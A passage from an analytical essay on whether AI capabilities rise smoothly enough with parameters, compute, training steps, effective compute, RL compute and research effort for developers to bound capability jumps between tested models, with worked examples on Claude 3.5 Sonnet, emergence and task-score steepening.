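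But a bound that assumes a fixed method does not cover much of what developers do. Epoch AI notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Tripling compute is a step of just under 0.5 on a base-10 log scale, so a bound of 20 points per tenfold increase allows less than 10 points of improvement. More compute also did not guarantee a lead. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly outperforming rival models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes that OpenAI itself considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

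Epoch AI counted only the final training run. OpenAI probably used more total compute, including experiments, to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, since its projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. If the input is total development compute, the comparison between the two models may no longer be an exception. But that input is closer to research effort than to the size of a training run. A developer can also correct compute for better algorithms, which gives effective compute.

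Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more compute than GPT-4.5. But even if growth in compute resumes, a bound on compute remains unsafe as long as developers can change their methods between models.

### Training steps

A training step, or gradient update, is one adjustment of the model's parameters. The training program takes a batch of data, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Developers plan the number of steps in advance but can stop after any step. They can also save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints. Outsiders can follow a training run only if the developer publishes its checkpoints.

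When the input is training steps, the bound compares a model with earlier versions of itself, whereas parameters and compute are usually used to compare finished models. Kulveit's developer, who halts when the curve of deception test results steepens, needs smoothness within a run, but a developer deciding how large to make the next model needs smoothness across models. Step counts are poorly suited to comparing across models, because a step in one run may use a bigger batch or a bigger model than a step in another.

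The weakest version of the assumption concerns a single training step. Garrabrant (2018), in *Robustness to Scale*, warned against safety proposals that depend on the parts of a system being similarly powerful. For example, if one part suggests plans and another looks for problems in them, the first may become more powerful than the second and learn to exploit its weaknesses. One commenter replied that their own scheme probably needed only to assume that one more gradient update does not make a model much better, which they thought was likely true. Another commenter objected that a model trained on both sides of an asymmetric game may improve faster at one side than the other. The assumption would then have to compare performance in two different roles, which makes it much stronger. The first commenter agreed that these games were the interesting case and that such a weak assumption would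 rarely be enough.

The single-step assumption is plausible largely because a step is so small. Pythia, a family of research models with public checkpoints, used training runs of 143,000 steps. If no step in such a run adds more than 0.1 points to a test scored from 0 to 100, a developer who tests every 1,000 steps could still see the score go from 0 to 100 between two tests. To limit the rise between tests to 10 points, the developer would have to assume that no step adds more than 0.01 points, which is a much stronger claim about how models learn.

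### Abrupt changes within a run

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe two well-known cases from 2022 in which a model's abilities changed quickly during training. In one, Olsson and colleagues studied induction heads, components that let a language model continue a pattern it has already seen. Given the sequence A B C A B, an induction head uses the first A B to help the model predict C. They measured how much a model gained from a longer context by subtracting its loss on the 50th token of a text from its loss on the 500th. This score changed abruptly as the induction heads formed, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, while the overall loss curve showed only a small bump.

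The other case is grokking, which Power and colleagues found in small networks learning modular arithmetic, the kind used for hours on a clock. A network soon got nearly all its training examples right but stayed close to chance on new ones. After many more training steps, its accuracy on new examples rose sharply. Barez and colleagues caution that researchers have seen grokking almost exclusively in closed domains like this one, and that nobody has shown that the quantitative findings carry over to pre-training large language models.

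A change can look abrupt because a logarithmic axis compresses the later part of a training run. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) therefore uses a linear axis of training steps. It studies a model with 3.6 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare's text one character at a time. Several statistical measures changed suddenly at the same point, as the model went from producing random fragments to coherent words. A logarithmic axis cannot explain this result, although the model is tiny.

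A more serious problem for smoothness is that the timing can be random. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size that used different random starting values. One task was to complete the repetition of a short string. At each of the two largest sizes, all ten models learned it, but at different points in training. At smaller sizes, some models never learned it.

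The probability a model assigned to the right answer stayed very low, then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints at most 1,000 training steps apart. Baherwani and colleagues traced the jump to attention patterns, which determine what earlier text the model uses for each prediction. When they copied the patterns of up to 16 attention heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, the earlier model gained most of the later one's ability.

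These results break a smoothness bound stated in terms of any of the three inputs. The ten models had the same parameter count, training compute and number of steps, and, unlike OpenAI with GPT-5, their developers had not introduced a better method between runs. If a skill appears in 40 per cent of runs, a developer who trains one model has a 60 per cent chance of not finding it. Repeating the run with a new random start then has a 40 per cent chance of producing the skill without a change in any input. A bound can allow for this by describing the average over many runs, which changes more smoothly, since Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models learn the task earlier on average. But developers of very large models can rarely afford to train each one ten times.

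The jumps also imply very steep slopes. Between steps 50,000 and 51,000, training compute grows by only 2 per cent, or 0.009 on a log₁₀ scale. If the probability of the right answer rises by 90 percentage points over that interval, the required *L* is about 10,000 points per tenfold increase in compute, some 500 times the 20 points in the earlier examples.

This comparison somewhat overstates the danger, because Baherwani and colleagues mostly tested a single prompt at a time. A benchmark averages over many questions, and its score will rise more gradually if models learn to answer them at different times. The random variation may also be smaller for broader abilities. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 study by van der Wal and colleagues in which capabilities generally appeared at similar stages across runs, although some runs differed substantially.

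Abrupt changes during a training run need not appear as jumps between finished models. If induction heads form by 5 billion tokens, a run of 15 trillion tokens passes that point when it is 0.03 per cent complete, so every model trained for that long will have them. A smoothness assumption across models can still hold despite such a change, but it is more likely to fail for abilities that appear late in training, since one finished model may have passed the point of change and the next may not have reached it.

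### What tests on checkpoints can catch

Regular tests can catch an ability that appears and stays. In Baherwani and colleagues' experiments, models that learned a task did not lose it later in the run. A developer who tests for such an ability will therefore find it at most one testing interval after it appears, and can then stop the run or return to an earlier checkpoint. If the ability takes several intervals to develop, the developer also gets some warning before it is complete.

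If an ability rises entirely between two tests, testers get no warning. For this reason, Barez and colleagues conclude that tests of behaviour at intermediate checkpoints offer limited assurance about the final model. Watching the loss at every step misses most of these rises, because they are too small to show up in the overall loss. Testers can also miss an ability they have no test for, and tests of pre-training checkpoints cannot show what post-training or better tools will later add.

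Researchers may be able to get an earlier signal from inside the model. In the grokking experiments, the components that eventually solved the arithmetic problems grew gradually while accuracy on new examples was still flat. Researchers can track this growth with a progress measure, a number calculated from the model's internals that rises as the mechanism forms. If this measure were used as the output, it would change more smoothly than the test score does. But researchers usually construct the measure by studying the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all the evidence for early warning is retrospective in this way. To be useful for safety, a progress measure would have to predict an ability that the developer has not yet seen.

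Fine-tuning can also help predict whether an ability will emerge. Barez and colleagues describe work by Snell and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability to do it appear in less capable models than it otherwise would. Snell and colleagues measured how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, and could then use small models to predict emergence in models with up to four times the compute.

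Barez and colleagues outline a procedure for acting on such signals: set an acceptable range for a chosen quantity in advance, monitor that quantity during the run, intervene if it leaves the range, and then test again. Researchers have demonstrated individual steps, but no published system carries out the whole procedure at scale.

### The three inputs compared

| | Parameters | Training compute | Training steps |
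|---|---|---|---|
| How to measure it | Count all parameters, or only those active for each token | Count operations, or multiply 6 × active parameters × tokens | Count gradient updates |
| Can the developer set it in advance? | Yes, exactly | Yes, to a close estimate | Yes, and can stop the run at any step |
| Can outsiders see it? | If the developer releases the model or the figure | Often only as a rough estimate | If the developer publishes checkpoints |
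| What it leaves out | Data, training method and elicitation | Better methods, elicitation and, on the usual count, post-training | Differences between runs, and anything added after the run |
| How equal inputs can give unequal outputs | More data, more experts for the same active count, or a different random start | A better method, as with GPT-5, or a different random start | A different random start, or a larger model or batch |
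| What a bound on it can compare | Finished models with the same ratio of data to parameters | Finished models with the same training method | Checkpoints of a single run |

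## Choosing the input: effective compute, post-training and research effort

A bound on training compute fails when a developer changes its methods between models, as OpenAI did between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Developers can try to fix this by counting better methods as part of the input, using *effective compute*, which is the compute an older reference method would need to reach the same result.

Suppose a developer triples its training compute and adopts a new method that needs only a third as much compute for any given result. Effective compute then rises by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9, which is an increase of 0.95 on a log₁₀ scale. If *L* is 20 points per tenfold increase in effective compute, the score can rise by at most 19 points. If the same *L* applied to training compute alone, which rose half as much on the log scale, the limit would be 9.5 points.

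Better methods account for a large part of the growth in effective compute. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, quotes Anthropic's estimate that the effective compute of leading models grew about 35 times a year between 2018 and 2024. Training compute contributed a factor of 4.2 and more efficient algorithms a factor of 2.8. Together these give a factor of just under 12, so the remaining factor of about 3 must come from something else.

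*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year on this scale, which is roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better algorithms would add about 0.3 units a year if training compute stayed constant, though the estimates range from 0.1 to 0.5. On the central estimate, better algorithms account for more than half of the improvement, and a bound on training compute does not cover that part.

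### Smooth by construction

To separate algorithms from compute, Ho and colleagues assume that

capability = k · ln(training compute) + b

where *k* is the gain from a given proportional increase in compute and *b* is the quality of a model's algorithms. They estimate *k* from families of Llama models whose members share a training recipe, and get an average of 0.168. With *k* fixed, each model's *b* is whatever remains of its capability after subtracting the compute term. Among the leading models *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing by *k* and taking the exponential gives a factor of about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year.

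A developer could now calculate effective compute by multiplying each model's training compute by exp((*b* − *b₀*)/*k*), where *b₀* is the algorithmic quality of the reference model. Substituting this into the formula gives

capability = k · ln(effective compute) + b₀

for every model without exception. All the points lie on a straight line, with a slope of 0.39 capability units per tenfold increase. No result could ever break a Lipschitz bound with that constant. If the next model turned out far more capable than anyone expected, the formula would assign it a very high *b*, and its effective compute would rise by exactly enough to put it back on the line.

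The circularity arises when a developer takes the efficiency factor from the same output it wants to bound. The bound is then certain to hold, but the developer learns the size of the step only after taking it. The problem doesn't undermine the work of Ho and colleagues, who set out to measure the speed of algorithmic progress.

To avoid this, the developer has to fix the factor beforehand, using a different output. It could train small models with the old and new methods, compare how much compute each needs to reach a given loss, and use the resulting factor in a bound on a large model's hacking score. This bound is informative because it could turn out to be false, but it also depends on the efficiency factor from small models applying to the large one.

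### A factor that changes with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by comparing the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM (long short-term memory) network. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. A developer who measured the factor at the higher loss and used it at the lower one would underestimate the step by 0.56 on a log₁₀ scale, or 11 points if *L* is 20.

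These networks had at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for large models are extrapolations. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the innovations they considered gave a 3,360-fold gain at 2023 levels of compute, including a factor of 352 from the move from LSTMs to early transformers. At the smallest scales, they estimate a total gain of less than 100-fold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had earlier estimated a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, and warned that gains depend on scale.

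The efficiency factor also depends on the reference method. Suppose a developer trains larger and larger transformers of one mixture-of-experts design, with training compute growing by a factor of 4.1 a year and a test score rising by 15 points a year. The models' efficiency factor grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2 relative to ordinary transformers. The slope is then about 18 points per tenfold increase in effective compute if the reference is LSTMs, and about 24 if it is ordinary transformers, so anyone stating a bound on effective compute must give the reference method along with *L*.

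A developer also cannot safely multiply the gains from separate improvements. Gundlach and colleagues measured gains one at a time and multiplied them to get a factor of 21.7, but the improvements together gave only 7.9. Overstating the gain is harmless when planning the next step, because the developer takes a smaller step than the rule permits. But it is dangerous when setting *L*, because it makes the distances between past models look longer than they were, which makes the slopes look gentler and *L* too small.

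Outsiders' estimates of the yearly factor vary widely. In Ho and colleagues' analysis, the estimates for the three Llama families are 5, 4 and 20 times a year, and with statistical uncertainty the range runs from 1 to 50. At 20 points per tenfold increase, a year of algorithmic progress with no extra compute could add between 0 and 34 points. A developer can run controlled comparisons of its own methods, so it probably gets a narrower range, but it still has to extrapolate to models it hasn't trained.

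### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In June 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In an internal test, the model received an open-source codebase and a written request, such as to fix a bug or add a feature. It solved 64 per cent of these problems, while Claude 3 Opus, the best model of the previous generation, solved 38 per cent. Anthropic's policy at the time required a full round of tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute, but Anthropic reported that the new model fell short of that threshold.

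A fourfold increase is a step of 0.6 on a log₁₀ scale. A rise of 26 points over a step of that size or smaller requires an *L* of at least 43 points per tenfold increase. An *L* of 20 would have allowed a rise of at most 12 points.

Other tests gave much smaller constants for the same pair of models. The table uses scores from Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* of October 2024, and its last column assumes a full fourfold increase. The real increase was smaller, so the true constants are higher.

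| Test | Claude 3 Opus (%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (%) | Smallest *L* (points per tenfold increase) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal coding test | 38 | 64 | 43 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 22.2 | 33.4 | 19 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.4 | 59.4 | 15 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.8 | 88.7 | 3 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 7.9 | 9.6 | 3 |

Ho and colleagues' capability scale provides an independent check on the size of the step. It rates Claude 3 Opus at 1.67 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81. With their average *k*, that difference corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase in effective compute, and the *k* values for individual Llama families give increases between 2.0-fold and 3.2-fold. Anthropic's report that the model stayed below fourfold is therefore believable. But if the step was 2.3-fold, the coding test score rose by about 72 points per tenfold increase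 in effective compute. Effective compute measured by general ability rose modestly, while coding ability, which is obviously relevant to autonomous AI, rose a great deal.

By October an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 78 per cent of the coding problems, and the small Claude 3.5 Haiku solved 74 per cent. Anthropic said neither model triggered the full protocol, although it tested the upgraded Sonnet extensively anyway. The upgraded Sonnet scores 1.97 on Ho and colleagues' scale, which corresponds to about 6 times the effective compute of Claude 3 Opus. That estimate puts it past the trigger if Opus was the baseline, but Anthropic may have used a later baseline or calculated effective compute differently.

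The test results show no harm from any of this. Anthropic concluded from its October tests that even the upgraded model needed no stricter safeguards in any domain. Capability was far enough below the danger level that it could rise steeply without reaching it. Had it been closer, a fourfold step would have been much too long for any danger that depends on coding ability.

The ratio of data to parameters is another source of error. A model with *N* parameters trained at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter uses 120*N*² FLOP. A model with *N*/3 parameters trained on 180*N* tokens performs about equally well but uses 360*N*² FLOP. A model with 3*N* parameters trained on 60*N* tokens uses 1,080*N*² FLOP.

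Suppose the developer has just tested the small model and is planning the large one. If the developer calculates effective compute by multiplying training compute by a factor for better methods, and the methods have not changed, the step is threefold and the bound allows the score to rise by 9.5 points. But the small model performs like one trained with only 120*N*² FLOP, so the step in effective compute measured by performance is ninefold and the score could rise by 19 points. Developers can easily underestimate the step in this way because they train many models on extra data to get small models that are cheaper to run.

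### Reinforcement learning

Post-training needs a separate input, partly because post-training compute can grow rapidly without adding much to total compute. DeepSeek's R1-Zero model used only 3.75 per cent as much compute for reinforcement learning (RL) as for pre-training, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). Repeating such a run with ten times the RL compute would increase total training compute by a third. A bound of 20 points per tenfold increase in total compute would then allow a rise of 2.4 points. OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold between its first reasoning model, o1, and its successor, o3.

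Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time measuring how the share of mathematics problems a model solves rises with RL compute. For one model and one set of training data, they fitted

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where *C* is RL compute, *R₀* is the success rate before RL and *A* is the ceiling. At *C_mid* the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets the steepness of the climb. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the curve is S-shaped, with slow gains at first, then a steep stretch, then a plateau.

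A curve of this shape satisfies a Lipschitz bound. It is steepest at *C_mid*, where the slope per tenfold increase is 0.58 · *B* · (*A* − *R₀*). Suppose the ceiling is 61 per cent, which Khatri and colleagues found for their best recipe, and take invented values of 20 per cent for the starting success rate and 2 for *B*. The smallest *L* that works is then about 47 percentage points per tenfold increase.

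A developer who has seen only the beginning of the curve would choose a far smaller constant. Going from a hundredth of *C_mid* to a tenth adds 0.4 points, and the next tenfold increase adds 20. The early part is also hard to fit, and Khatri and colleagues generally left out the first 1,500 hours. They could predict well from later points, and the curve they fitted to the first half of a 100,000-hour run closely matched the second half.

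But changing the recipe can change the ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, *A* rose from 0.52 to 0.61, a gain of 9 points at high compute from a seemingly technical detail. They also found recipes that did better with little compute and worse with a lot, so a developer who relies on a small trial can pick the wrong one. A bound on RL compute is therefore plausible for one recipe once the run is well under way, but it doesn't protect the developer from surprises at the start of a run or when the recipe changes.

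### Compute at time of use

A model can also do better on a task when its users use more compute to run it, even without further training. Anthropic gave the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 50 steps instead of 15 on OSWorld, a test of computer use, and improved the prompt. Its success rate rose from 14.9 to 22 per cent. On the AIME mathematics test, taking the most common of 64 answers instead of a single answer raised the score from 16.0 to 27.6 per cent, or about 6 points per tenfold increase in the number of answers.

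Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, use more of this input. Gundlach and colleagues note that these models save roughly tenfold in pre-training compute but cost much more each time someone uses them. Anthropic left OpenAI's o1 out of its comparison tables because of the computation o1 does before answering.

A developer can limit the number of steps and the length of answers while the model runs on its own servers. Once the developer releases the parameters, anyone can run the model with as much compute as they can afford. The safety claim then has to cover the largest compute budget a plausible attacker could have, and tests at the ordinary budget are a poor guide to how the model performs with that much compute.

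### Adding distances

With several inputs, the bound needs a rule for turning separate increases into one distance. Let Δp, Δr and Δu be the increases in pre-training compute, RL compute and compute at time of use, each on a log₁₀ scale. A developer can give each input its own constant and add the results:

rise in output ≤ L_p · Δp + L_r · Δr + L_u · Δu

Suppose the constants are 20 points per tenfold increase for pre-training compute, 30 for RL compute and 10 for compute at time of use, and the margin below the danger level is 25 points. The developer could double pre-training compute (6 points), triple RL compute (14 points) and double compute at time of use (3 points), for a total of about 23. It could not increase RL compute tenfold, because that alone would use 30 points.

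Adding the limits for the three inputs gives a safe bound as long as each constant holds at every level of the other inputs. The three changes can then be treated as happening one after another, so the total rise cannot exceed the sum of their limits. Some other rules give lower limits. If each constant is 20 points per tenfold increase and each input rises tenfold, adding allows 60 points. Combining the inputs by Pythagoras's theorem, as perpendicular directions, allows about 35, and counting only the largest increase allows 20. An output that gains 20 points from each input would exceed both lower limits, so anyone who uses them needs evidence about changing the inputs together.

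Changing one input at a time may miss the effect of changing both together. Suppose the score rises by 10 · Δp · Δr. Increasing either input alone from its current level adds nothing, so a developer who tried each separately would set both constants to zero. But increasing both tenfold adds 10 points, and increasing both a hundredfold adds 40.

RL and pre-training also interact, though less dramatically. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that pre-training loss strongly predicts how well a model performs after a given amount of RL. The prediction is tighter with more RL compute and weaker for performance before RL. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that, in experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a larger model matched a smaller one's performance using one-sixth as much RL compute as the smaller model. An *L_r* measured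 on today's base model may therefore be too low for the next one, and the developer has to choose a value for a base model that does not exist yet.

Effective compute is a special case of the adding rule. Multiplying the factors for compute, algorithms and other improvements, as Anthropic did to get 35-fold growth per year, means adding their logarithms and giving every source of progress the same *L*. The coding scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggest that this is too simple for at least some outputs.

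### Research effort and calendar time

*Research effort* is the work of finding better methods and building new models. It includes researchers' time, compute for experiments and, increasingly, work done by AI systems. Its advantage as an input is that new methods usually take effort to find, so the bound can cover them without anyone calculating an efficiency factor.

The returns to research effort have been uneven. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the change from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72 per cent of all efficiency gains at 2023 levels of compute, measured on a log scale. Most other improvements contributed little. But they also found that the transformer's advantage was modest in small models and grew with compute. A developer would therefore have seen the gain gradually if it tested at each increase in compute, but all at once if it went straight to a large model.

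Calendar time is a worse choice of input if AI systems take over research, which is why Google DeepMind's continuity assumption leaves it out. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, has a model that shows how far the two inputs can diverge. Capability is an index that runs from 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. It grows at the rate

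gain per month = φ · √(research compute)

where φ is the productivity of research. Gan assumes that φ rises tenfold over the course of the index, because better models are better researchers, and that compute doubles every six months. Going from 0 to 1 takes 18 months. The first half of the index takes about 15 months and the second half about 3.

From start to finish, the monthly gain increases 28-fold. Most of this comes from the tenfold rise in productivity. The rest comes from an eightfold rise in compute, which multiplies the gain by about 2.8, the square root of eight. The gain per unit of research compute increases only 3.5-fold, because returns to compute diminish. The first half of the index uses about two-thirds of the research compute and the second half one-third, a far more even split than in calendar time, where the first half takes 15 months and the second takes 3.

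A bound per unit of research compute would therefore need a constant 3.5 times the initial slope, and a bound per month would need one 28 times the initial slope. Yet a gentle slope in research compute does not guarantee that a developer has time to react. In the model, capability takes six months to rise through the first tenth of the index and about ten days to rise through the last tenth. If a round of tests took a month, capability could rise by a quarter of the index during the last round.

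These numbers follow from Gan's assumptions, and he describes them as an illustrative scenario. The 18 months come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the tenfold rise in productivity is assumed. The model shows that capability could rise fairly smoothly with research effort and still rise steeply over time, but not whether it will.

Some evidence already suggests that no single constant per year holds for long. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the capability of leading models over time and found a break in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before the break and 0.69 after it. The break is suggestive at best, because their method still found an acceleration 38 per cent of the time in simulated data that had none. But a developer who had set *L* at 0.4 units a year in early 2024 would soon have had to raise it.

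A pause can also make the constant per year wrong. If a developer in Gan's model stops capability research for a year while its compute keeps growing, it will have four times as much compute when it resumes. If it devotes the same share of that compute to research as before, it will then advance twice as fast from the same level of capability.

### Measuring and enforcing research effort

A developer that uses research effort as the input has to decide how to count the work of better AI researchers. If it counts only compute, the slope rises as the researchers improve. Adjusting for their productivity risks the same circularity as effective compute. In Gan's model, for example, the developer could define effort as φ · √(research compute), added up over time, and capability would then equal effort whatever the value of φ.

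Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) proposes watching the pace of software progress instead. If a developer's algorithmic progress normally halves the compute needed in a year, progress three times as fast will cut it to an eighth. At 20 points per tenfold increase in effective compute, a year's algorithmic progress would add 18 points rather than 6. Forethought recommends measuring software progress every two months and pausing if three years' worth happens in 18 months and AI is plausibly the cause, unless strong protections are in place. Staff surveys and randomised trials, in which only some researchers get the AI's help, could establish how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

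This measures results after the progress has happened, and it has all the problems of the efficiency factor. It is useful as a warning only if the acceleration is gradual, so Forethought adds a test of whether AI can carry out research tasks by itself, meant to rule out a sudden acceleration before it starts. Such tests require judgement, and Anthropic (2026) has acknowledged that it relies increasingly on subjective assessments and that it is getting harder to rule out that its models have reached its threshold for AI research ability.

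Enforcing a limit from outside is harder still. Inspectors can count chips, but research effort depends on what the chips are used for. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) lists what a regulator would have to observe under several proposed rules. To set minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, the regulator would need to know how a developer classifies its compute. To make developers use older models for their research, it would need to know which model is doing that research. A model writing code for a customer may look much the same from outside as one writing code for the developer's next training run.

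A regulator could avoid the classification problem by limiting total compute, since research cannot use more than the total. That limit is easier to verify, but a developer could still shift compute from customers to research without changing the total. In Gan's baseline, research gets half of the compute, so its share could at most double.

Even a complete record of a developer's own research effort would not include what the developer learns from others. In Gan's scenario, a follower six months behind the leader initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's ideas, so it advances more than five times as fast as it would from its own research alone. A bound based on the follower's own effort would have to allow for those ideas, and the follower cannot know in advance when the leader will publish its methods or lose control of them.

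## Choosing the output: loss and task scores

Loss has the best record of changing smoothly among the outputs a bound could limit. Wei, Tay and colleagues noted in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that loss curves already spanned more than seven orders of magnitude of scale. Under Kaplan and colleagues' formula, a single limit on the change in loss, 0.31 nats per tenfold increase in training compute, holds from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

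However, these curves describe well-tuned models. Before training, a developer chooses hyperparameters, which are settings such as how far each training step moves the parameters. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried random settings on models with 4 million to 268 million parameters. They found no scaling law with 4 settings per size and could not estimate one reliably with 16. A rough law appeared at 64 settings and an accurate one at 256. Larger models were less sensitive to the choice of settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million.

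A developer who finds better settings for a badly tuned model lowers its loss without adding compute, which breaks a bound on loss whatever the value of *L*. The bound should therefore cover only models that have been thoroughly tuned, although the problem probably shrinks as models grow.

### What loss leaves out

Suppose a bound allows loss to fall from 1.9 to 1.8 nats per token in the next model. A safety team cannot tell from this whether the model will be able to break into a hospital's network. Nobody knows which loss corresponds to the danger level, so the team has no value for *T* to put into the step rule.

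Loss is also an average over all the tokens in a large body of text, and very few of them depend on any one dangerous skill. Suppose one token in 100,000 does. If the model learns the skill, the probability it gives the right token might rise from under 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, which lowers the loss on those tokens from 5 nats to 0.1. The average loss falls by only 0.00005 nats. A bound of 0.31 nats per tenfold increase in compute would allow a fall of that size with 0.04 per cent more compute, so the model could gain the skill over a very small increase in compute and stay well within the bound.

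Anyone who states a bound on loss also has to name the text used to measure it, because that choice can change how models compare. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a commonsense test, both groups followed the same curve of score against loss when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on programming code, the C4 models seemed much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the same switch reversed which collection looked better. A team worried about hacking would do better to measure loss on code than on news articles.

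### From single steps to whole tasks

Task scores come closer to what a safety team wants to know, but they can rise much more steeply than the skills behind them. Take a task with *n* steps, all of which must succeed. If the model succeeds at each step with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes the whole task with probability

P = pⁿ

Now let *p* rise by a steady 15 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute, on a task with ten steps.

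| Training compute | Success per step | Whole-task success | Rise since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 50% | 0.1% | – |
| 10× | 65% | 1.3% | 1.2 points |
| 100× | 80% | 10.7% | 9.4 points |
| 1,000× | 95% | 59.9% | 49.1 points |

A developer who had trained only the first three models and scored only whole tasks would see a slope of at most 9.4 points per tenfold increase. The next slope is five times as steep, although the underlying skill shows no unusual change.

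The slope of whole-task success *P* with respect to success per step *p* is *n* · pⁿ⁻¹, where *n* is the number of steps. With ten steps, *P* rises 1.3 times as fast as *p* when *p* is 0.80, 6.3 times as fast when *p* is 0.95, and nearly ten times as fast as *p* approaches 1. So if success per step satisfies a Lipschitz bound with constant *L*, whole-task success satisfies one with constant *n* · *L*, and no smaller constant is sufficient for tasks where the model becomes nearly perfect at each step. A task of 100 steps can multiply the slope by 100, and raising *p* from 0.95 to 0.99 on such a task increases whole-task success from 0.6 to 37 per cent.

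The developer can justify a larger step than multiplying *L* by *n* allows. Suppose the danger level is 50 per cent on the ten-step task, the tested model succeeds at 80 per cent of steps, and *L* for single steps is 15 points per tenfold increase in compute. Ignoring measurement error, the margin on the whole task is 39 points. Dividing this by 150, which is *L* multiplied by *n*, gives a permitted step of 0.26, or 1.8 times the compute. But the model reaches 50 per cent on the whole task only when *p* is 0.933, so the margin per step is 13.3 points. Dividing that by 15 gives a permitted step of 0.89, or 7.7 times the compute. The second calculation permits more because it uses the actual curve relating *p* to success on the whole task, while the first assumes the curve's steepest slope throughout.

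That longer step is safe only if the formula correctly describes how steps combine. If a model has a raw success rate of 80 per cent per step but notices and repairs half of its errors, its effective rate is 90 per cent, and it completes the ten-step task 35 per cent of the time. The developer who expected 11 per cent has already lost most of the margin. Dependence between steps matters too, because whole-task success would equal *p* if all ten steps succeeded or failed together. The developer should therefore measure whole-task success directly wherever it can, and use the per-step figures to judge how steeply the curve could rise from there.

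A pass mark can steepen a curve even when a task has only one step. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the example of a hidden score that rises steadily with the logarithm of scale, on a test that is passed only when the score exceeds a threshold. The result jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so no finite *L* can bound it. A benchmark with many questions is smoother because their thresholds differ. If the hidden score gains one unit per tenfold increase in compute and the thresholds are spread evenly over five units, the benchmark rises by 20 points per tenfold increase. If they are spread evenly over half a unit, it rises at a rate of 200 points per tenfold increase. *L* therefore depends on how similar the questions are in difficulty, which the test's designer controls.

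### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about how many of the sharp rises in published results come from effects like these. Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. On one arithmetic test, scores for OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at 2 × 10²² FLOP. Scores for Google's LaMDA models did the same at 10²³ FLOP.

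Another of their examples is Word in Context, a test of word meaning. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one worked example, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google later got well above chance with PaLM, a model of the same general kind, by scaling it from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters. GPT-3's developers had seen a flat curve and suspected the design, when a bigger model was enough. A developer relying on that curve would also have set *L* close to zero.

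Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that these jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. Most of the apparent cases in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, used either multiple-choice accuracy or exact match, which gives no credit for an answer with one wrong character. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.30 and the three wrong ones 0.31, 0.20 and 0.19, and a slightly larger model swaps the first two figures. Accuracy on the question goes from 0 to 1, while the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities, improves only from 0.66 to 0.64. When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced accuracy with the Brier score, and exact match with the number of edits needed to correct the answer, the curves became smoother and easier to predict.

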